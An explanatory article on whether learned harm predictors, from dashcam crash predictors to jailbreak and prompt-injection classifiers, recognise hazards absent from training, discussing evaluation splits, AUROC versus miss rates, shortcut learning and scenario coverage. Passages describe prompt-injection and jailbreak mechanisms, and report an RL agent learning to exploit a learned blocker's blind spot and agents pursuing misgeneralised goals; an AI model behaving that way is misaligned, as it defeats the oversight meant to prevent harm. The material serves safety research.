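# Can a learned sense of danger transfer to hazards never seen in training?

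## What is a learned sense of danger, and how can its transfer be tested?

A harm predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a situation, a request or an action is to cause harm. People label examples as dangerous or safe, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Some harm predictors process video from a dashboard camera and warn of a coming crash. Others screen what users type to a chatbot. In both cases the training examples are finite, but there is no known limit to the hazards that a car or a chatbot can meet. A learned sense of danger transfers if the model also recognises hazards that were missing from its training examples. Studies of transfer often seem to disagree, and one common reason is that some test hazards much more similar to the training examples than others do.

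### Harm predictors and scenario libraries

*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from driving, a model built from the videos of Nexar, a dashcam company. At each moment of a video, the model uses all the frames so far to estimate the probability that the filming car will collide with something within a fixed time. The openly released version was trained on 1,500 videos, balanced between incidents and normal driving. Under its labelling rule, near misses count as dangerous, because only an emergency manoeuvre prevented the crash, but a crash two lanes away is irrelevant. When the team relabelled three older datasets by this rule, they found that between 40% and 92% of the accidents did not involve the filming car. A model trained on the original labels would therefore have learned a different sense of danger from the same videos.

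The system usually sounds an alert when the predicted probability of an accident exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, as *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) describes. Developers try to catch as many accidents as possible, as early as possible, while keeping false alarms below an acceptable limit.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to separate malicious from benign prompts (text given to a language model). The main classifier is a probe, which takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing its input) rather than the words themselves. The probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b. The 18 datasets used contain about 105,000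 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent processes).

A harm predictor's scenario library is the finite set of dangerous and safe cases on which developers train or test it. Such libraries have official standing in vehicle safety. ISO (2022), the international standards body, publishes guidance for evaluating automated driving systems scenario by scenario during product development. The French transport ministry's directorate, DGITM (2025), publishes a list of driving scenarios and says that European and UN rules aim to cover the widest possible range of "reasonably foreseeable situations". The people who maintain these libraries know that they are incomplete. The ISO standard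 has an annex on random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, and the roadmap of TNO (2024), a Dutch research organisation, discusses expanding its library together with the "heavy-tail problem", the large number of situations that are each very rare.

### Four distances from the training examples

If developers train a crash predictor only on footage of cars and pedestrians in one city, some hazards it might later encounter will have more in common with that footage than others do.

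| Distance | Definition | Example for this model |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | An unseen example of a listed hazard type, from the same source as the training data | Another pedestrian stepping off a kerb in the same city |
| New source | A listed hazard type, recorded somewhere the training data did not come from | A pedestrian in a foreign city |
| New type | A hazard type absent from training that does harm in a way some training examples also did | A mattress falling from a truck |
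| New mechanism | A hazard that does harm in a way no training example did | A flooded underpass |

The mattress looks unlike anything in the library, but it endangers the car as another vehicle would, by being in its path as the distance between them shrinks. A model that has learned something general about closing speeds might flag it. That knowledge doesn't help with the flooded underpass, where there is no approaching object or collision, and the danger is that the water stalls the car and may trap the people inside.

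A hazard's distance is relative to a particular library, so it changes when the library does. Once developers add clips of falling mattresses, the next falling mattress is a new instance. Telling a new type from a new mechanism also takes some judgement. A flood and a parked truck could both be loosely described as "something ahead that the car should not drive into", which would make the flood only a new type. It is more useful to describe hazards by how they cause injury, since that is what a warning has to track.

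The same scale applies to language. Suppose a classifier has learned only from jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Another role-play prompt from the same forum is a new instance, and one from a different forum is a new source. A prompt in which the user argues at length that breaking the rules would be the ethical choice is a new type, but the mechanism is the same because a user is still persuading the model to produce forbidden output. An instruction that an attacker hides in an email to make an AI assistant send them the user's search history is a new mechanism, because the user is now the victim.

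### Three ways to split the data

Experimenters control distance by choosing which examples to withhold from training. In a random train-test split, they shuffle all the examples, train on most and test on the rest. Every test case then closely resembles some training examples, so the result measures performance on new instances. In a leave-one-source-out test, they withhold everything from one dataset, city or camera fleet. In a held-out-type test, they withhold every example of one hazard type, whatever its source, and test on that type.

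Fomin tested the same kind of probe with all three designs, measuring AUROC (often written AUC), the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.996 with random splits. Its score fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training, and withholding whole categories of prompt lowered it by a further 2.8 percentage points. The random split overstates the probe's performance because prompts from one dataset resemble each other in format and style. Eleven of the 17 datasets used for testing (after two were merged) were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a feature that merely identifies the dataset also predicts the label, even though this shortcut has no lasting connection to danger.

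The middle figure measures more than the effect of a new source. For example, only one of Fomin's datasets consisted of attempts to extract a secret password, so withholding it removed a type as well as a source. The effect of withholding a whole category also varied. Accuracy on plain harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets in that category were withheld, but accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The two harmful-request datasets lie close together in the model's activations, so when only one was withheld, training on the other apparently made up for it.

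Driving studies suggest that a model can perform almost as well on footage from a new source. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) reports on a model trained on one large dashcam collection and tested on two others without adjustment. By most measures, it beat a model trained on the first collection's own examples, but it did slightly worse on the second. The openly released model of Goldshmidt and colleagues transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Nexar's own test videos and 0.87, 0.77 and 0.70 on three outside collections. The two lowest scores come from collections with no safe videos, so the team took safe clips from the opening seconds of crash recordings. These scores may be lower because those clips are harder to tell apart from dangerous ones.

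In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) held out each of five jailbreak strategies in turn, training on all the others and testing on the one left out. Two details made the held-out strategies closer to the training data than this design suggests. Three of the five belong to one broader group, so when one of those was held out, related strategies remained in the training set. A classifier with a little over 80% accuracy also assigned most of the strategy labels, so some examples of the held-out strategy probably stayed in training.

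Tests on held-out attacks can therefore differ in difficulty, even when they share the same design. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families with no false alarms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that probes typically averaged under 70% accuracy on held-out attack methods, and sometimes scored below chance. The attacks in the first study all try to expose a chatbot's hidden instructions. This similarity probably explains some of the difference in results, though the detectors also differ.

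No standard split tests transfer to hazards with a new mechanism. An experimenter would have to withhold every type of hazard that shares the mechanism, and because datasets usually label only types or sources, someone must group the types by mechanism by hand. All of these designs are also complicated by the fact that many harm predictors start from a large model already trained on huge amounts of unlabelled video or text. For these predictors, "held out" means only that a hazard is absent from the labelled examples, and the large model may already have processed many instances of it.

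### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Once a threshold is set, a harm predictor's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. AUROC requires no threshold because it compares the score of every dangerous case with that of every safe one. The following table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.50.

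| Cases | Scores | Flagged | AUROC against the safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe clips | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 1 of 10 (false alarm rate 10%) | |
| Five dangers of listed types | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 5 of 5 (miss rate 0%) | 49 of 50 pairs = 0.98 |
| Five dangers of a new type | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.65 | 1 of 5 (miss rate 80%) | 46 of 50 pairs = 0.92 |

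Five dangerous and ten safe clips make 50 pairs. For the listed types, the model orders one pair wrongly, scoring a dangerous clip 0.55 and a safe one 0.60. For the new type it orders four pairs wrongly, so AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92. The miss rate rises from 0 to 80% because the model gives the new dangers lower scores and the threshold hasn't changed, even though it still ranks them above nearly all the safe clips. A threshold of 0.33 would catch all five with no extra false alarms, but the developers would need examples of the new type to choose that threshold.

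Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) give the general reason in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. If every score in the table were halved, both AUROC figures would stay the same, but the threshold of 0.50 would catch nothing. A high AUROC can also accompany a high miss rate when the safe cases score as expected. Suppose a threshold allows false alarms on 1% of safe cases, and every danger of a new type scores just below it but above the other 99% of safe cases. AUROC is then 0.99 and the miss rate is 100%.

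Real detectors show milder versions of this. The most distinctive strategy that Hawkins and colleagues held out of training was the appeal to ethics. The detector's AUROC was 0.99 on this strategy, against 0.997 on known ones, but its miss rate was 8% instead of 1.7%. In driving, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, tested a crash predictor whose training videos contained few animals. At a fixed threshold of 0.75, it gave warning before 94.9% of pedestrian incidents but only 66.1% of animal incidents, although its AUROC for animals was 0.948. Some of those misses are unavoidable because an animal can leap into the road too late for any warning. But a successor trained on over four times as many videos, with animal crossings among the targeted additions, gave warning before 78.9% of animal incidents, so part of the shortfall was due to the original model.

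Safe cases can shift as well. Developers commonly set the threshold so that only a small share of harmless examples, say 5%, score above it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did this for jailbreak detectors using a tidy collection of written instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector's false alarm rate on the language model Llama-2 rose from the intended 5% to 23.6%. Resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought false alarms back under control, but detection rates were then low for some families of attack, despite a high AUROC.

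Changing a detector's threshold can restore its performance only if it still generally ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) examined how safety filters with thresholds set on chat prompts handled instructions to robots. For one set of harmful instructions, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00, and resetting the thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions closed most of the gap. For instructions that only implied the harm, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, and thresholds that flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions still missed between 13% and 62% of the harmful ones. Both AUROC and the miss rate are needed to distinguish these two situations.

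### Recognising danger, recognising unfamiliarity, acting safely

A harm predictor gives a high score to inputs it predicts are dangerous. Danger is easy to confuse with novelty, which is what out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for when it tests whether an input differs from the data a model was trained on. An input can be dangerous but familiar, such as a child running into the road, or unfamiliar but harmless, such as a parked carnival float.

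Nor does unfamiliarity coincide with error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch a model's wrong predictions, and that ranking monitors by how well they spot unusual inputs can pick the wrong one. As *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, models also make mistakes on their own training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that many detectors do not measure novelty in the first place. Some measure the model's uncertainty, which an ordinary but ambiguous scene can also raise. (Anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal data without any list of hazards, raise the same issue.)

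Acting safely is another separate ability, which a system can lack even when it recognises danger well. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. They changed nothing else except the object's shadow, so any change in a driving model's plan must come from the inserted object. The six models mostly drove on. In the best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, one model still produced an unsafe plan 62% of the time. Two of the models write out their reasoning before planning, and they often identified an inserted pedestrian as a hazard but failed to account for it in their plans. Pedestrians and cars are among the most familiar road hazards, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the failure. After brief extra training on edited scenes, another of the models learned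 to brake hard, including for objects absent from that training.

Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026), in *BADAS-3.0*, traced a similar gap to the choice between plans. Their model proposes six paths. They tested it on 89 pairs of dashcam clips, each pairing a real incident with a hazard-free moment from the same recording. To pass, the model had to avoid the collision in the incident clip and not brake hard or swerve in the hazard-free clip. It passed 20% of the pairs when it chose a path using a ranking trained to imitate human drivers. It passed 39% when it chose from the same six paths using a second ranking, which takes the model's own risk score into account and favours safer paths when risk is present. The hazard-free clips matter because a rule of always braking hard avoided the collision in 98 of 100 incidents but also braked unnecessarily in 93% of the hazard-free clips.

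## Why might a predictor recognise a danger it was never shown, and why might it not?

A harm predictor can recognise a hazard missing from its training examples only if something it learned from other hazards also applies to the new one. We might expect this because hazards vary much more than the ways they do harm. A model that has learned to estimate the time left before a collision would also work for a fallen mattress and other objects that nobody thought to film.

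People routinely infer that something is dangerous without having experienced it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that chemists avoid certain chemicals that no human has encountered. They suggest that an AI system with a good model of its environment, learned only by exploring its safe parts, might likewise work out which untried actions would be catastrophic.

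The argument holds only if the model has learned what causes the harm. But training favours any rule that reproduces the labels, and a rule based on something that merely accompanies the cause may do so just as well.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a simple crash predictor receives two cues about the nearest object ahead. The time cue is 1 if the car will reach the object in under two seconds at current speeds, and 0 otherwise. The appearance cue is 1 if the object looks like a car or a person, and 0 otherwise. In every dangerous training clip, the nearest object is a car or pedestrian less than two seconds away. In every safe clip, it is a tree or road sign at least two seconds away. Each cue alone therefore predicts perfectly whether a training clip is dangerous.

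Like Fomin's probe, the predictor turns a weighted sum into a score. It applies the standard logistic function to w₁·time + w₂·appearance + b. Because the two cues are always equal in training, the weights affect the training scores only through their total, w₁ + w₂. Suppose training ends with a total of 6 and b = −3. The table shows three ways of dividing that total.

| Weights (time, appearance) | Dangerous training clips | Safe training clips | Fallen mattress, one second away | Parked car, well off the road | Flooded road |
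|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3, 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0, 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

All three models score identically on the training clips, and a random train-test split could not distinguish them either. The mattress can, because only the time cue responds to it. A model that relies on appearance misses the mattress and also raises a false alarm for the parked car.

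The predictor can't recognise the flood, however the weights are divided between the two cues. With no object ahead, both cues are 0, so the flood gets the same score as a safe clip. Adding a cue for water depth would not fix this, because that cue would be 0 in every training clip and training would never adjust its weight.

How the weights divide depends on the training procedure and on how strong each cue is. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical adjustments and end up as in the middle row. If the appearance cue had the value 2 instead of 1, it would supply four-fifths of the total after the same training, and the mattress would score only 0.14. A real network has to compute its own cues from pixels. Appearance is probably easier to compute because it is visible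 in a single frame, while closing speed requires comparing frames.

### Shortcuts in real networks

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the objects appeared in other places, so it had learned location.

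Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network's design also mattered, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. They also explain that under the most common training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and that even very large datasets still contain shortcuts.

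A shortcut can fail even when the type of hazard stays the same. In one medical case, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly poorly in X-rays from other hospitals, although the disease was the same. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

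A model that has learned a shortcut can still recognise some new hazards, because it generalises when the features it relies on are present in the new data. The appearance-based model in the table would flag an oncoming car of a make it had never encountered, and would get full marks on a test that used only unfamiliar cars. Success on some new hazards is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what causes the danger. The useful tests include cases where the cause is present without the features that usually accompany it, or where those features are present without the cause.

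### When an agent learns the wrong goal

The same ambiguity can affect what a system does as well as what it recognises. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

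Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

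Increasing the number of levels alone helped far less. A later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin on the right. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that is closer to a learned sense of danger. An agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collected and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, and when a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but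 kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. It had learned to protect itself without fully learning to do so only when there was a threat. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

In both games, the remedy was to train on examples in which the two goals required different actions. Designers can supply such examples only if they know what is going to change, and Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty. They also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models' predictions differ. In the table above, this method would refer the mattress to a person, since the three models score it at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, but not the flood, which all three score as safe. Asking a person every time the predictions differ could also make a system too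 cautious to be useful.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they give little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a general limit on how badly a classifier can do when conditions change. They call the setting that supplies the labelled training data the source, and the setting where the classifier will be used the target. For any rule h in the class of rules that the model could learn:

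target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½·d + λ

The source error is the share of cases that h gets wrong under training conditions. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The divergence, d, is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

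The limit follows from combining three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of the best joint predictor plus the rate at which the two predictors disagree on target cases. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their disagreement rate on source cases. They can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source cases is at most the sum of their source errors.

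To illustrate each term with the toy example, suppose the model can learn only four rules: flag an object when the time cue is 1, when the appearance cue is 1, when both are, or when either is. All four rules make no errors on the training clips.

| Target cases | Source error | ½·d | λ | Limit on target error | Actual error, time rule | Actual error, appearance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
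| Only fallen mattresses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only flooded roads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 1, but the two rows reach it for different reasons. For mattresses, λ is 0 because one rule works in both settings. The training clips give no reason to choose that rule, though, because the time and appearance rules never disagree on the source. They always disagree on the target, which makes the divergence large. For floods, all four rules give the same wrong answer, so the divergence is 0 and the limit comes entirely from λ. In this example, the new type of hazard raises the divergence and the new mechanism raises λ. The actual error can also be lower than the limit. The time rule makes no errors on mattresses, although the formula does not guarantee that.

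Developers can estimate the source error from held-out training data. Estimating the divergence requires recordings from the target, but not labels. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the better it does, the further apart the two settings are. Estimating λ also requires labels for the target cases, because its definition includes target error. For a hazard that nobody has recorded, developers have no target recordings or labels, so they can estimate only the source error. Unlabelled recordings alone could mislead them. In the flood example, the recordings would show a divergence of 0 even though every rule fails.

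*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) offers an alternative limit, based on how far the two settings fail to overlap. This seems to describe an unrecorded hazard more naturally, but measuring the overlap would again require some knowledge of the target.

### Why a better algorithm is not enough

People who apply this theory usually assume that λ is small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a cleverer algorithm cannot remove the need for such assumptions, even if it has labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and any given input has the same correct label in both settings. If either the divergence or λ can be large, then for every algorithm there is some target on which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about at least half the cases.

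The proof uses two worlds that produce identical data. In both, inputs are points on a line. The labelled source cases fall on odd-numbered points and are all safe. The unlabelled target cases fall on even-numbered points, which are all dangerous in one world and all safe in the other. No point appears in both settings, so both worlds satisfy the guarantee about labels. Because the data are identical, an algorithm must choose its predictions in the same way in either world, but every prediction about a target case that is right in one world is wrong in the other. Its error rates on target cases in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

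A developer with a thousand unlabelled clips of water on roads has a similar problem if none of the labelled clips contain water. The labels would be the same whether the water stalls engines or only forms harmless puddles.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that transfer must fail. In one of the two worlds the algorithm does well. It needs an assumption that rules out the other world, and the paper leaves open which assumptions about the relationship between source and target might do this. For the mattress, it would be enough to assume that anything solid is dangerous if the car is about to hit it at speed. A designer could build that in by removing the appearance cue. For the flood, the assumption would have to be about water and engines. Footage of collisions provides no support for it, so it would have to come from an engineer or from other data, such as the text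 and video used to train large models before they receive any danger labels.

Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed for learning can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled cases from the target domain, which are often much easier to collect than labelled ones, but there are none for a hazard that has never been recorded.

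### Learned fear and learned blockers

Some of the earliest direct tests of a learned sense of danger used reinforcement-learning agents in simple games. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to stop agents from repeating known mistakes. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the agent's recent memory, and further training can overwrite what it learned. The team added a separate network, the fear model, to predict the probability of catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever the agent died, the program permanently stored the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It then lowered the value of any action in proportion to the fear model's score for the next state.

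In a game where the rewards increase towards the edge of a cliff, ordinary agents continued to fall off occasionally, while agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model reduced deaths, but in Seaquest it raised scores and left the death rate about the same. How far ahead the model looked also mattered. When agents had to balance a pole on a cart, some fear models signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to recover. Every agent faced the same game in training and testing, so the fear model only had to recognise new instances of the same dangers.

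To prevent catastrophes from the start, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have caused one. They then trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over from the person. In two of the three games the catastrophes were simple, such as moving a paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, and the blocker prevented all of them. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had been rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

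Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player, was harder. The agent could score more by dying and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second, so it benefited from any death that the blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The coyote was a familiar danger, and apparently only the unusual position on the screen made the blocker miss it. However, labelling mistakes had also contributed. Spending 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retraining the blocker cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no oversight.

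Saunders and colleagues also calculated how long the labelling takes. They multiplied the number of catastrophes needed by the number of observations per catastrophe and the time to label each observation. For Pong this was 120 × 166 × 0.8 seconds, or a little over four hours. The safer a system already is, the longer it takes to collect examples of the dangers that remain. If the Pong agent had attempted the catastrophe only once per 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

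In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of layouts and tested them on others. In small grids containing one square of lava, a standard agent trained on 1,000 layouts still entered the lava on some unseen ones. Adding a blocker made this less common, as did averaging the outputs of nine separately trained agents. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the blocker reached its goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves.

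Kenton and colleagues did not try the blocker in a simplified version of CoinRun, where the only hazard was lava, and averaging five agents there made no significant difference. This is probably because a CoinRun agent can jump and land in the lava several steps later, with no way to change course in mid-air, whereas in the grids the fatal move comes one step before the lava. Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels, but it helped less over ten steps or after training on more levels. The test layouts contained the same lava as the training layouts, so transfer was unreliable even to new instances, the shortest of the distances.

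*Look Before You Leap* (2021) combines human intervention with a learned model of the environment, so that the agent can simulate an action's consequences before taking it. Simulation could in principle extend to a danger the agent has never met, provided that the learned model is accurate there. The method also stores unsafe examples separately, as Lipton's team did earlier, so that the far more numerous safe ones do not displace them. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a fear signal modelled on biological fear and based on memories of earlier encounters. This signal can extend to a new danger only if that danger resembles an old one.

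Another approach is to look for the ambiguity. The 2023 CoinRun study also tested an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any rewards there, and reports that it learned to pursue the coin. This approach still requires access to the changed levels, and a predictor has no equivalent examples when a hazard appears for the first time.

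## How much danger lies outside a list of known scenarios?

Engineers can estimate how often new hazards will turn up by counting how many times each known hazard has occurred. If a test fleet keeps reporting the same few kinds of hazard, its list is probably nearly complete. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably many others that haven't occurred yet.

### The Good–Turing estimate

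Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this reasoning to machine learning, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of events recorded so far, and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them. To see why this works, we can pick one recorded event at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It would be a surprise only if no other recorded event were of its type, which is true of N₁ of the N events.

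The algebra gives the same answer and doesn't require knowing how many types exist. If a type makes up a share p of all events, the probability that it occurs exactly once in N independent events is N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N and adding up the results for all types gives Σ p·(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the average chance that an event belongs to a type absent from the N − 1 events before it.

Suppose a test fleet records 244 safety events in 157,561 miles, and 12 types of event occur only once (these figures are invented). The formula gives 12/244, so about 4.9% of the next events will be of a new type. At an average of one event every 646 miles, that means a new type about every 13,000 miles. The estimate is rough because so few types were seen once. A different 157,561 miles of the same driving could easily have produced 8 or 16 such types, for an estimate of 3.3% or 6.6%.

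Unlisted types of danger can account for most of a harm predictor's misses even when they are a small share of all dangers. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered cases and its accuracy on the rest, each weighted by its share of all cases. Suppose 4.9% of dangers are of unlisted types, and a predictor catches half of those and 99% of the others. It catches 96.6% of dangers overall, but unlisted types make up more than 70% of its misses.

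### Dividing the list more finely

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. The table shows three ways of sorting the same 244 invented events.

| Events sorted by | Types seen once | Chance that the next event is of a new type | Miles per new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they could injure someone | 2 | 0.8% | 79,000 |
| Kind of hazard | 12 | 4.9% | 13,000 |
| Kind of hazard, weather and road layout | 61 | 25% | 2,600 |

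The first row is an estimate of how often the fleet will meet a new mechanism. The last row also counts familiar hazards in unfamiliar combinations, such as a pedestrian on a roundabout in fog. Engineers could therefore claim from the same records that their list covers 99% of events or only 75%. The most useful division for judging a harm predictor separates two cases only if the predictor might handle one and fail on the other.

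The number of scenario classes grows quickly as scenarios are divided more finely. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) builds classes from features that are either present or absent, such as oncoming traffic. If the features are independent, three of them give 8 classes, and 20 would give over a million.

Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, they got 78 categories, and more of the data fell into categories with few examples. When they divided another set of sensor data even more finely, about 95% of the recordings fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they treat the match as a sign of a general pattern. But they chose how to divide both datasets, and coarser categories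 would have lowered both figures. They also calculated these shares directly from the recorded frequencies, so categories with no examples contributed nothing.

### Measuring the coverage of driving libraries

Researchers who study libraries of driving scenarios have mostly asked how much data is needed to reveal a missing type. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to complete a set. They take the known scenario types with their frequencies, add one imaginary type with a chosen frequency, and simulate random draws until every type has come up. They repeat this many times to find the number of draws that is enough 95% of the time. If engineers have recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type,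 they conclude with 95% confidence that no type at least as common as the imaginary one is missing.

The method usually required about 3,000 recordings to rule out a missing type of scenario that occurs 1 time in 1,000, about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 300,000 or more for 1 in 100,000. The number grows this way because the chance of missing a type with frequency p in n independent recordings is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is 3/p.

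Unlike the others, the set of frequencies for city driving required 46,007 recordings even when the missing type was as common as 1 in 1,000. Some types already on the list were much rarer than that, and the simulation ran until those types had appeared too. Three of the four sets of frequencies were fictional, and the other came from US driving data sorted into only six types.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the method to highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). A neural network sorted the scenarios into categories. To rule out a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set contained 9,841 scenarios, enough for 64 categories but not for 128 or 253.

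This is compatible with the finding by Hauer's team that the number of types made no difference, although Roßberg and colleagues regard the two results as contradictory. Hauer's city example shows the same effect, which depends on how rare the rarest listed type is. Finer divisions create rarer types. For a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, all three of Roßberg's divisions required about 300,000 scenarios. The frequencies are not those of real traffic, because Roßberg's team balanced the data to include roughly equal numbers of cars changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right and staying in lane.

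The coupon-collector test also covers only one missing type at a time. If 10,000 types were missing and each occurred once in a million scenarios, together they would make up 1% of all scenarios, but a test for types as common as 1 in 100,000 would not rule them out. The Good–Turing formula estimates the combined share of all missing types.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measured how much of the recorded driving their categories describe. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from the highD dataset and found that about 75% of all moments fell within at least one scenario. In the other 25%, either there were no other vehicles nearby or none of them fitted a category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. They point out that a category as vague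 as "driving on motorway" would do the same, but could leave out important details. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which also depends on whether the recordings lack relevant details, and leave measuring completeness to future work.

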